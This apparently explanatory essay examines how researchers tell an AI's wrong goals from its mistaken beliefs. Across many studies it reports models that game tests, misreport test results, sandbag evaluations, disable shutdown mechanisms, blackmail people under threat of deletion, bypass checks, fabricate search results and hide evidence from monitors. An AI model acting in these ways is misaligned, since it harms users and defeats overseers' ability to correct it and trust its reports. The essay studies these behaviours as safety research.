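K2.5's own explanations were of limited use, because its justifications gave the right motives in the wrong order. When Singh and Kroiz made it justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, although removing the ethical content had the largest effect. It did rank human rights first when they forced it to choose.

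### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts

The best worked example of a search for bad intent involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which the model has to set up a check for a software library and then save a small file of its own. The check looks for type errors (places where the code uses the wrong kind of data) whenever somebody saves a change to the project's history. The library is already full of these errors, so the check blocks the model's file. The model can either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

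The model's chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding the work on purpose or had misunderstood the task.

If the model was avoiding work, it should take fewer shortcuts as the number of errors to fix goes down, and the rate of shortcuts did fall smoothly. If it mistakenly thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The investigators concluded that the shortcuts were intentional and that the model had a real disposition towards laziness.

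These tests rule out only one false belief. A model that greatly overestimated the time needed for the repairs, or wrongly thought it had only a few steps left, would also take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors. The tested model's remark about the amount of work could reflect either an inflated estimate or too little concern for the user's instructions. The same difficulty arose with Agents A and B. To separate these explanations, a test would have to give the model a reliable estimate of how much work the repairs would take.

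The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object to the shortcut. They let it choose the scope of a review of its work, where a narrow review would miss the shortcut and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi knew, they expected it to try to hide the shortcut by choosing the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but they never saw this pattern.

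*Model Incrimination* describes the result as an argument from absence of evidence, with confounds that limit confidence in it. Kimi may have suspected a test, failed to understand the options, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

Some invented numbers show how much such a test can establish. Suppose investigators start with even odds that Kimi knew it was going against the developer's wishes, and think that there is a 60% chance that the review test would expose a model that knew. After a negative result, the probability that it knew is

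$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

If the other 40% comes from something that stays the same in every run, such as Kimi not understanding the options, a thousand more runs will leave the figure at 0.29. The investigators would have to design a different test to lower it.

The case also shows that the verdict depends heavily on the definition. Under the post's standard, misalignment depends on what the model knew, so the investigators report no substantial evidence of it. But the shortcuts are still goal failures if a stable preference for less work causes them.

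### What the model knew

Singh and Kroiz used a guessing game to get closer to the question of knowledge. The model has 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each guess, a program replies "higher" or "lower", but the reply is correct only 70% of the time. The program's source code shows which file contains the number. Kimi K2 Thinking read the number from the file in 76.8% of runs, while the more capable Kimi K2.5 did so in 6%.

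After a run in which it had cheated, Kimi K2 Thinking called reading the file a legitimate solution about 80% of the time. When Singh and Kroiz described the same behaviour in the third person, the model never called it legitimate. They see a degree of rationalisation here. The model has the knowledge it needs to recognise cheating, but doesn't apply it to its own case. This is hard to classify as either a false belief or a wrong goal. If Kimi sincerely regards reading the file as legitimate while it is playing, it has a false belief, but it may hold that belief only because it is convenient.

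The game also gave Kimi some reason to suspect a trick. A reply that is right 70% of the time carries at most

$$1 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.12$$

bits of information, so 15 replies carry at most about 1.8 bits. Picking out one number in 1,024 takes 10. Apart from the small chance of hitting the number with a guess, no honest strategy could work reliably, and a player might reasonably wonder whether the leaked file was the intended solution. Kimi did cheat less as the replies became more accurate. Even when they were always right, though, and ordinary halving of the range would have found the number, it still read the file in 8.1% of runs.

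Kimi's decision about whether to cheat was also unstable. When Singh and Kroiz restarted its reasoning from different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65.3% of runs with one and 37.7% with another. It tended to cheat when it began by thinking about the rules and the grading, and tended not to when it went straight to the mathematics. Investigators therefore can't learn much about the model's general disposition from a single run.

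The way a model cheats can sometimes help investigators tell the two failures apart. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which one test contradicts the specification. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes and never explained the conflict. In a search task, it added a line that returned the answer the faulty test expected for that test's exact input, kept a correct algorithm for every other input and reported that all tests had passed. It is hard to see how the model could have singled out that input without noticing the conflict.

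Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of its 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict clearly and asked the team to correct the test. Its explanations are good evidence that it knew it was breaking the specification. On a strict reading of the knowledge standard, they count against Kimi K3 more clearly than Gemini's silence counts against Gemini, although most developers would much rather work with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 may also have expected the team to approve, in which case it did not knowingly act against their intent. Across 200 written dilemmas in an earlier questionnaire, Gemini had chosen a shortcut only twice and Kimi K3 never had.

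### Worrying behaviour with milder explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. The cases show how varied such explanations can be, but not how often they are right, because its authors chose them to persuade readers that a bad action doesn't prove bad intent. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when testers fed it fake defamatory content about its developer, Anthropic. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the content for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and it had been trained to ignore prompt injections.

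In one of the clearest cases, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have switched them off, even after being told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour, which people could easily read as a wish to survive, came from ambiguity about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. It disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown came first.

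This is good evidence against a strong drive to keep running, because such a drive should persist despite a clearer instruction. But a model with a weak drive could also pass the test, if it slightly preferred to finish its work but always obeyed an explicit ranking. The difference may not matter much to an operator who can write the ranking into every prompt.

The blackmail result is harder to interpret. In tests where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed people in 86% of runs. The prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail.

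These findings weaken the claim that Claude blackmails people to survive, and they show that the headline figure depended heavily on the prompt. They do not exonerate the model, because it still resorted to blackmail in nearly one run in five without the instruction. It had been told to think hard about its prospects, not to blackmail anyone, so the instruction's effect is not evidence that the model misunderstood what blackmail is.

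The 68-point drop has at least two possible explanations. Claude may have wrongly taken the instruction as a hint that the testers wanted a dramatic response. Or the instruction may have made it think through its situation, which brought out a willingness to harm people that would otherwise not have shown. Both explanations predict that removing the instruction will lower the rate. To separate them, investigators could keep the instruction and add a credible statement that nobody wants the model to harm anyone. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that works alone for days may well start thinking about its situation without being told to.

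Some of the other explanations on the list do not involve confusion. Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions to finish its tasks, which the user would not have endorsed. The explanation was that an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals outweighed the riskiness of the actions. This is less sinister than a plot, but a model that gives too little weight to risk has a fault in its goal, the same one as Agent B.

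In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths, and often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the testers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The post takes this as a sign of poor judgement, but the test can't show whether the question worked as a reminder or as a deterrent. A daily form asking employees whether they have taken money from the till might reduce both carelessness and theft.

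Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many studies attributing human-like misalignment to models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. The milder explanations need the same scrutiny, as the argument over one OpenAI model showed.

### The dispute over o3

Singh and Kroiz also studied deliberate underperformance, where a model scores worse on a test than it could. DeepSeek R1 did this when the test materials gave it an apparent reason to. Its chain of thought showed that it was often unsure whether the user wanted a high or a low score. Singh and Kroiz made two sets of edits to clear up this confusion without ordering the model to do its best. The edits almost eliminated the underperformance in R1 and completely eliminated it in OpenAI's o3.

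They concluded in their post that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models, although they also said they were less sure about o3, whose full chain of thought they couldn't read. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study, had tested o3 at length, and one of its co-authors objected to the conclusion. The study had found that o3 underperformed when a high score would affect its own deployment or abilities, but not when a high score would have unrelated consequences. If o3 had merely been confused about what the user wanted, it should have underperformed in both cases.

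One of the post's authors replied that the consequences for deployment might have been uniquely confusing, because only they clashed with the wording of the task. The critic then produced results from versions without that wording. o3 still underperformed in many of them, but still did not when the consequences were unrelated. The author accepted that this answered his objection and said he regretted the strength of the original conclusion. He thought confusion could still explain o3's behaviour in the post's own test, but that the evidence was far from conclusive.

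They still disagreed about what it means when an edit removes bad behaviour. The critic suspected that some edit could do this for almost any misbehaviour, even in a model deliberately trained to underperform. The author answered that he had not searched for an edit that happened to work on o3, since he had developed both sets of edits on R1 and they worked on o3 at the first attempt. That makes a lucky result less likely, but the model could still have the goal of avoiding the consequences and act on it only when the instructions are vague enough to provide an excuse.

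The critic also warned that reasoning models often reason their way to believing that the user wanted whatever they were already inclined to do. If he is right, finding confusion in the chain of thought doesn't settle which failure occurred, because the goal may have produced the confusion. Kimi's view of the leaked file, similarly, seemed to depend on whether Kimi itself had read it. The claim the critic was defending was modest, however. The 2025 study says only that avoiding the consequences explains part of o3's underperformance, so confusion could explain the rest.

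### When the text is no guide

All these investigations began with someone reading the chain of thought. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this as essential, because investigators need it to find out which questions to ask. A monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not have helped with the fake search results unless somebody had thought to ask about prompt injection. Future models may reason in a less readable form, or not in text at all.

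A model's chain of thought can be fluent and still leave out the real cause of its answer. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small model to use hints about the answers in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. It scored 98% with the hints and 38% without them. Its chain of thought never mentioned the hints and gave plausible but made-up reasoning. A counterfactual test that removes the hints exposes this immediately, but the investigator must first suspect them. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measures that take little compute to detect such problems, including cases where a model writes meaningless filler while it does the real computation internally. The paper validates these measures on models trained to have these faults.

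Investigators could instead look inside the network. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how much that helps in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They built CHIVE, a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and investigates it automatically. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments for each case, in which it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error because the names of some parameters gave it a small false belief.

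Karvonen and colleagues got thousands of questions from the experiments, each with a known answer, of the form "would this edit change the behaviour?". They put the questions to another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, which could read the original transcript. Some versions of the agent could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, its internal activity as it processes text. They tried three such tools, all of which had helped in earlier exercises where researchers had to discover what someone had trained into a model.

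None of the tools worked better than reading the transcript, for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour. In the Gemma case a tool did help, by revealing that the model expected to generate a random integer between two limits. In other cases the output failed to identify what mattered or misled the agent.

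They warn against reading too much into this because most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and a plan to fool a grader may have a clearer internal trace. In system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, developers also often use these tools to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate.

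But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have left the permissions alone, which is a claim about cause. They think causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools improve. An investigator who finds a false belief in a network therefore still has to show that the model acted because of it before attributing the failure to that belief rather than to a wrong goal.

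To tell the two failures apart, investigators usually have to rerun the incident, which isn't always possible. They need at least the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time, and if the model used live services on the internet, they may never be able to recreate the situation exactly. Their findings also depend on how much access they have to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets out what an investigator can collect and analyse at each level of access, and identifies major gaps for those who see only a system's inputs and outputs.

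Researchers can check their methods on models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. A more direct test of whether investigators can tell the two failures apart would use two models that take the same harmful action for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a rough version of this test, in which a model has to pay back a friend. One model has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other sends it to the false address by mistake, because the experimenters replaced the correct address everywhere in its records. A good investigation should incriminate only the first model.

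The two failures will be hardest to tell apart in models that are better at concealment. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But it noted that Sol showed substantial awareness of being tested, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, since they may only have learned to avoid detection.

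## How each failure changes as systems grow more capable

METR's worry about later models is connected to the prediction that capability failures will become rarer as systems improve, while goal failures will persist or get worse. This prediction is much of the reason the distinction between them matters. If it is right, researchers gain little by working on capability failures that would disappear in larger models anyway.

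A false belief usually lowers an agent's score whatever its goal, so training tends to reduce false beliefs, and does so more effectively with larger networks and more data. But training does not correct a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour in training as the right one, because the score is the same. Greater skill then makes the wrong goal more harmful, much as a stronger pump would let the irrigation agent drain more of the river.

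The contrast is not quite that sharp, because training also can't correct beliefs about situations it doesn't include. The apple-collecting agent may have kept picking up shields because it still expected monsters. A more capable model also has a better idea of what its designers want, which might make the intended goal easier to learn, but the model could understand that goal without adopting it.

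The prediction would be wrong if goal failures fell as fast as mistakes without anyone working on them, or if the most capable systems kept making the same mistakes on the same tasks. Any test has to hold the tasks fixed, because people give better systems harder work, so the number of mistakes could stay level even while the systems improve.

This fits a result from the MASK benchmark, where larger models were more accurate but no more honest. However, the most detailed measurements of how failures change use categories other than goal and capability.

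### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

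Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total over all the tasks $q_i$:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

At 0, the model goes wrong in the same way every time. At 1, its errors are pure scatter.

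In the coding tasks, a result is 1 if the model's code passes a unit test (a small automatic check) and 0 if it doesn't. For a test that the model passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals the pass rate, $p$.

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
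|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Between the second and third rows, the model becomes far more reliable, but its error-incoherence nearly doubles because squared bias falls faster than variance. Variance's share of the error can therefore rise even as both kinds of error decrease.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on probabilities. With $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the probabilities the model gives in one run and $\bar f$ for a geometric average of those probabilities over all runs, the error is

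$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term plays the part of squared bias and the second of variance. They got similar patterns with other versions of the split.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. The systems of late 2026 are far more capable. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as self-preservation. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each. They also asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models for a probability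 for every option, so that uncertainty could appear in the probabilities instead of leading to a random choice.

Their most robust finding, which held on every kind of task, is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On GPQA, the rise was nearly identical for all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger models got more answers right. On the software repairs, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence but had the steepest increase, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly.

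*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises the worry that models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty may explain why longer runs are more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this. They split the runs on each question or repair at the median length and found that the longer runs were much more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. The critic still wasn't convinced, and another of the study's results gives some reason for doubt. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, so length by itself probably doesn't make the answers more inconsistent. A model that is unsure in a particular run may both think for longer and reach an unusual answer.

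The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest group.

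The paper also includes an older survey by a co-author, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who originated the hot mess theory. Four people listed 60 entities (AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions), five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings reflect 11 people's impressions, and the question they answered mixes several ideas. A commenter on a post about the study pointed out that a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google just because its goal is simpler.

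### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The experiment closest to learned optimisers used small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to copy an ordinary optimisation program that moves a point downhill, in steps of fixed length, to the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A\,(x-b)$$

Here $b$ is the bottom of the bowl, and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The program produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The networks learned from these paths to write out the next step, digit by digit, given the current position. In the test, each network took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

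As the networks grew larger, they ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to act consistently over long sequences. If the same held for powerful AI, the order would be the reverse of the one predicted, because the AI's goals would improve before its ability to pursue them.

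However, the set-up favours this conclusion. Every training path led to the same bottom, so, unlike in CoinRun, no rival goal fitted the data equally well. The networks also always picked their most likely digit, so there was no randomness in their choices. The scatter seems to come from the different starting points, and a network with a consistent error about one part of the bowl would add to it.

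### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues expect variance-dominated failures to resemble industrial accidents. Their example, from a blog post, is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The AI isn't trying to cause a meltdown, and on another day it might run the plant without trouble.

Averaging several attempts can reduce variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging $E$ answers, for $E$ up to 32, cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size and did not change the bias. Averaging is not an option for actions that can't be repeated, such as operating a reactor.

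The comparison with industrial accidents fits only some of them, because others come from consistent errors. In 1983 the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. This was an industrial accident in the ordinary sense, but the system would presumably have made the same mistake again in the same conditions.

### Consistency is a different axis

Goal failures and capability failures can each be consistent (bias) or inconsistent (variance). So bias is not the same as goal failure, or variance as capability failure, though the study's framing encourages that reading.

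| | Capability failure | Goal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same error every time (bias) | Agent A trusts the year-old backup log and deletes the folder in every run | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Different errors each time (variance) | A coding agent loses its way in a long repair, at a different point in each run | Claude Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, switches between two answers at almost every attempt |

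A fixed false belief produces bias. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a real case that may belong with Agent A, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often took test environments for puzzles with unconventional solutions, or for simulations where its actions had no consequences. It could reason and act with complete competence and still repeatedly go wrong in the same way.

Hägele and colleagues chose the Sonnet 4 example because it was among the most variable in their data. It is the least certain entry in the table, because the model may have had no settled preference and because answering a multiple-choice question differs considerably from taking an action.

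A stable goal can also produce variable results. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got the coin in 59% of levels. If we treated those levels as repeats of one task and scored only whether the agent got the coin, 59% of its error would count as variance, although it may have pursued the same wrong thing throughout. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem with language models by repeating the same question. But a commenter on their study raised a related problem: the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A poker player, for example, may bluff unpredictably while consistently trying to win.

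The study comes closer to the question of goals when it divides bias into two gaps, one between what the model does and the training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful second gap, because everyone wanted a correct answer or a passed test. They worry that where developers score the wrong thing, this gap will come to dominate as the other errors shrink with capability. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

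The researchers who doubt that powerful AI will coherently pursue a goal it wasn't trained for still accept the prediction for badly written base objectives. Their data support the first half of the prediction on fixed tasks, where larger models make fewer errors. The data provide very little evidence about the second half, because the models had hardly any chance to learn a wrong goal from those tasks.

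### The critics and the replies

The main published criticism is a post by the forum user RobertM, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He thinks that Hägele and colleagues could honestly have reported that error-incoherence rises with task length, but that they selectively emphasised results on model size. He writes that in most of the size experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

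One of the researchers replied that two of the three settings showed a robust positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the survey and the imitation optimiser, and the results for the third, which used real language models, were mixed. The revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

RobertM also objects that a share reveals nothing about danger. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone. If we take his second figure as squared bias, these are almost exactly the numbers for a model that does one particular harmful thing in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance that it does so at least once is

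$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The researcher answered that this would still be a much better position, because the model's unintended goal would not stay the same across copies or over time. That is a good answer if the harm requires many copies to cooperate or one copy to persist for weeks, but a poor one if a single run can do the damage, for example by deleting a database that has no backup.

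RobertM also complains that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation while pursuing a hidden goal. The researcher replied that a schemer fits the framework as a case of bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but during testing it behaves well, and people can measure only its unintentional mistakes. RobertM makes this point in the discussion, saying that such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly during measurement.

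They also disagree about how hard it is to build an optimiser. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are dynamical systems, which move from state to state as they produce text, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replies, using an argument he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare in that sense, yet training finds them because it searches in a particular direction. The researcher agrees, and says that developers have to work hard for every such property. He thinks that training a model's error down to zero makes it both a perfect optimiser and perfectly aligned with the training goal.

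The last step holds only for situations that training covers. The CoinRun agent did well until somebody moved the coin.

In a separate reply, another member of the team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team member also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A commenter who had defended the study against RobertM called it extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

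### When cheating becomes strategic

Reward hacking provides evidence for the other half of the prediction. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. A strategic cheat, in the ordinary sense, exploits a loophole for what it stands to gain, while an unstrategic one may just stumble into it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a reason to expect this change. It says that reward hacking stops being a collection of local bugs once models can reason about how people evaluate them.

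*If we had a misalignment warning shot* found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously on puzzles, and that prompts did little to stop it. Most of the cheating disappeared when the model had to play against a human. An inability to follow the rules can't easily explain that change, but a belief that cheating at a solitary puzzle hurts nobody might.

Strategic cheating fits the prediction, because these models seem to use greater skill to exploit the score as well as to solve the task. But the finding concerns how models cheat, and it doesn't establish that more capable models cheat more often or do more harm. It also comes from a small set of environments and from models that differ in training as well as skill. In the guessing game with the leaked answer file, the more capable Kimi K2.5 cheated far less often than Kimi K2 Thinking, so goal failures could become both rarer and more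 deliberate.

This would also complicate the measurements of variance. Suppose a model's only goal is a high score, and it tries each problem honestly but cheats when it gets stuck. Over 30 runs of the same task, it would produce a mix of honest solutions, failures and exploits. Hägele and colleagues' measure would record a good deal of variance, even though the model's goal never changed.

A model that learns to cheat doesn't necessarily learn anything worse. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a large set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring to find out what else they would learn. The models learned to exploit the scoring but did not become egregiously misaligned, though some of what they carried over to other situations still puzzles the researchers. This is some evidence against the idea that a wrong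 goal spreads by default, at least in models of this strength.

Developers can also change the trend. In its alignment assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that what it calls "biased reasoning" has decreased across its production models over time, and it tentatively credits updated training environments. If that is right, later and more capable models improved because people worked on the fault, so the improvement doesn't contradict a prediction about what would happen if nobody did. Anthropic also warns that reward hacking is becoming harder to reduce, and acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the incidents.

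## Whether the two failures need different remedies

Developers can try to improve a system's understanding of its situation, change what it pursues, or limit what it can do. They need to know whether its goal or its capabilities failed before choosing, because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse.

### Better predictions with the wrong goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain how this could happen in a planner with two learned parts, a world model and a reward model (their term for the learned objective).

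Improving the world model will probably reduce capability failures, because more of the planner's plans will work out as predicted. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the planner will reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

In an invented example, a failed plan is worth 0 to the designers. A successful one is worth +1 if the planner has the right goal and −10 if it has the wrong one. A better world model raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9.

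| | Expected result at a success rate of 0.5 | Expected result at a success rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong goal | −5 | −9 |

The same improvement gains 0.4 in the first row and loses 4 in the second. If the developers don't know which planner they have, and think there is a probability $q$ that its goal is wrong, the change they should expect is

$$0.4(1-q) - 4q = 0.4 - 4.4q$$

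This is positive only if $q$ is below 1 in 11. The order of repairs matters too. Correcting the goal first raises the planner's value from −5 to 0.5, and improving its predictions then raises it to 0.9. Improving the predictions first also leads to 0.9 in the end, but the planner's value drops to −9 until developers correct the goal.

The argument holds only if the goal does more harm the better the planner achieves it. If achieving the wrong goal were worth +0.5, better predictions would help in either case. The argument also requires that developers can improve one part without changing the other. In a single large network, training that improves the predictions may also improve or worsen the goal. Ngo and colleagues claim only that the improvement could backfire, and they offer the two-part planner as a source of intuitions about less tidy systems.

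### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around a similar distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) covers AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups the risks by the remedies they need rather than the kind of damage they cause.

| Risk | What happens | Example | Main remedies |
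|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately makes the system do harm | A hacker uses it to attack infrastructure | Vetting users, monitoring them, protecting the model from theft |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm its developers didn't want | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Better supervision, broader training, monitoring, limited access |
| Mistakes | The system doesn't know that it will do harm | It overloads a power line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | More capable systems, automatic safety checks, gradual deployment, no use where the stakes are extreme |
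| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems cause harm together, with no single one at fault | AI companions draw people away from real relationships | New norms and institutions |

A single incident can involve several of these. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system "knew", and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* took its definitions from them. But they use "knew" very broadly. They count a harmful output as misalignment if it has an intrinsic reason, meaning one present in the system or its training that the designers wouldn't endorse, even if the system can't put that reason into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a system makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody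 has told it about the funeral.

So this distinction doesn't separate goals from beliefs. In one of their examples, training rewards a share-trading system for making money and penalises it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but they still classify this as misalignment. By the same reasoning, if Agent A ignores the date on the backup log because training rewarded quick deletions, its false belief counts as misalignment, but if somebody forged the log, the deletion is a mistake.

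This makes some sense as a guide to remedies. More capability wouldn't fix the trader, because its training rewarded the convenient belief. But it fits ordinary lack of skill badly. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and a lack of capability is as much inside the system as a bad goal is.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" leaves mistakes out of the rest of its plan, on the grounds that normal safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. It gives two main exceptions. A system doing research might develop a dangerous technology without realising it, and armies might deploy AI in extreme situations because their rivals do.

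Their first remedy for mistakes is to make systems more capable, but this makes a planner with the wrong goal more dangerous. Remedies for misalignment may also create risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches would in principle avoid this. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm.

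### Training where the goals come apart

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the goal failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. They counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as capability failures, separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end.

A similar remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained each successive agent with a larger region. The agents improved, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still worked well enough. For the remedy to work, training has to vary enough that an agent pursuing the wrong goal does badly.

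After training with randomly placed coins, the agents pursued coins in new places, so the change extended beyond the levels they had trained on. But they may have had no concept of a coin without that training, so the remedy may have taught them to recognise coins as well as to pursue them. It worked without anyone having to know whether the agents had lacked the concept, the goal or both.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how to find such levels automatically. Ordinary training aims for a high average score over a fixed mix of levels. Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score that the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with $V$ as the expected score under the intended goal, regret is

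$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The agent is then trained to minimise its worst-case regret. An adversary, usually another program, keeps searching for levels where the agent's regret is high and adds them to its training.

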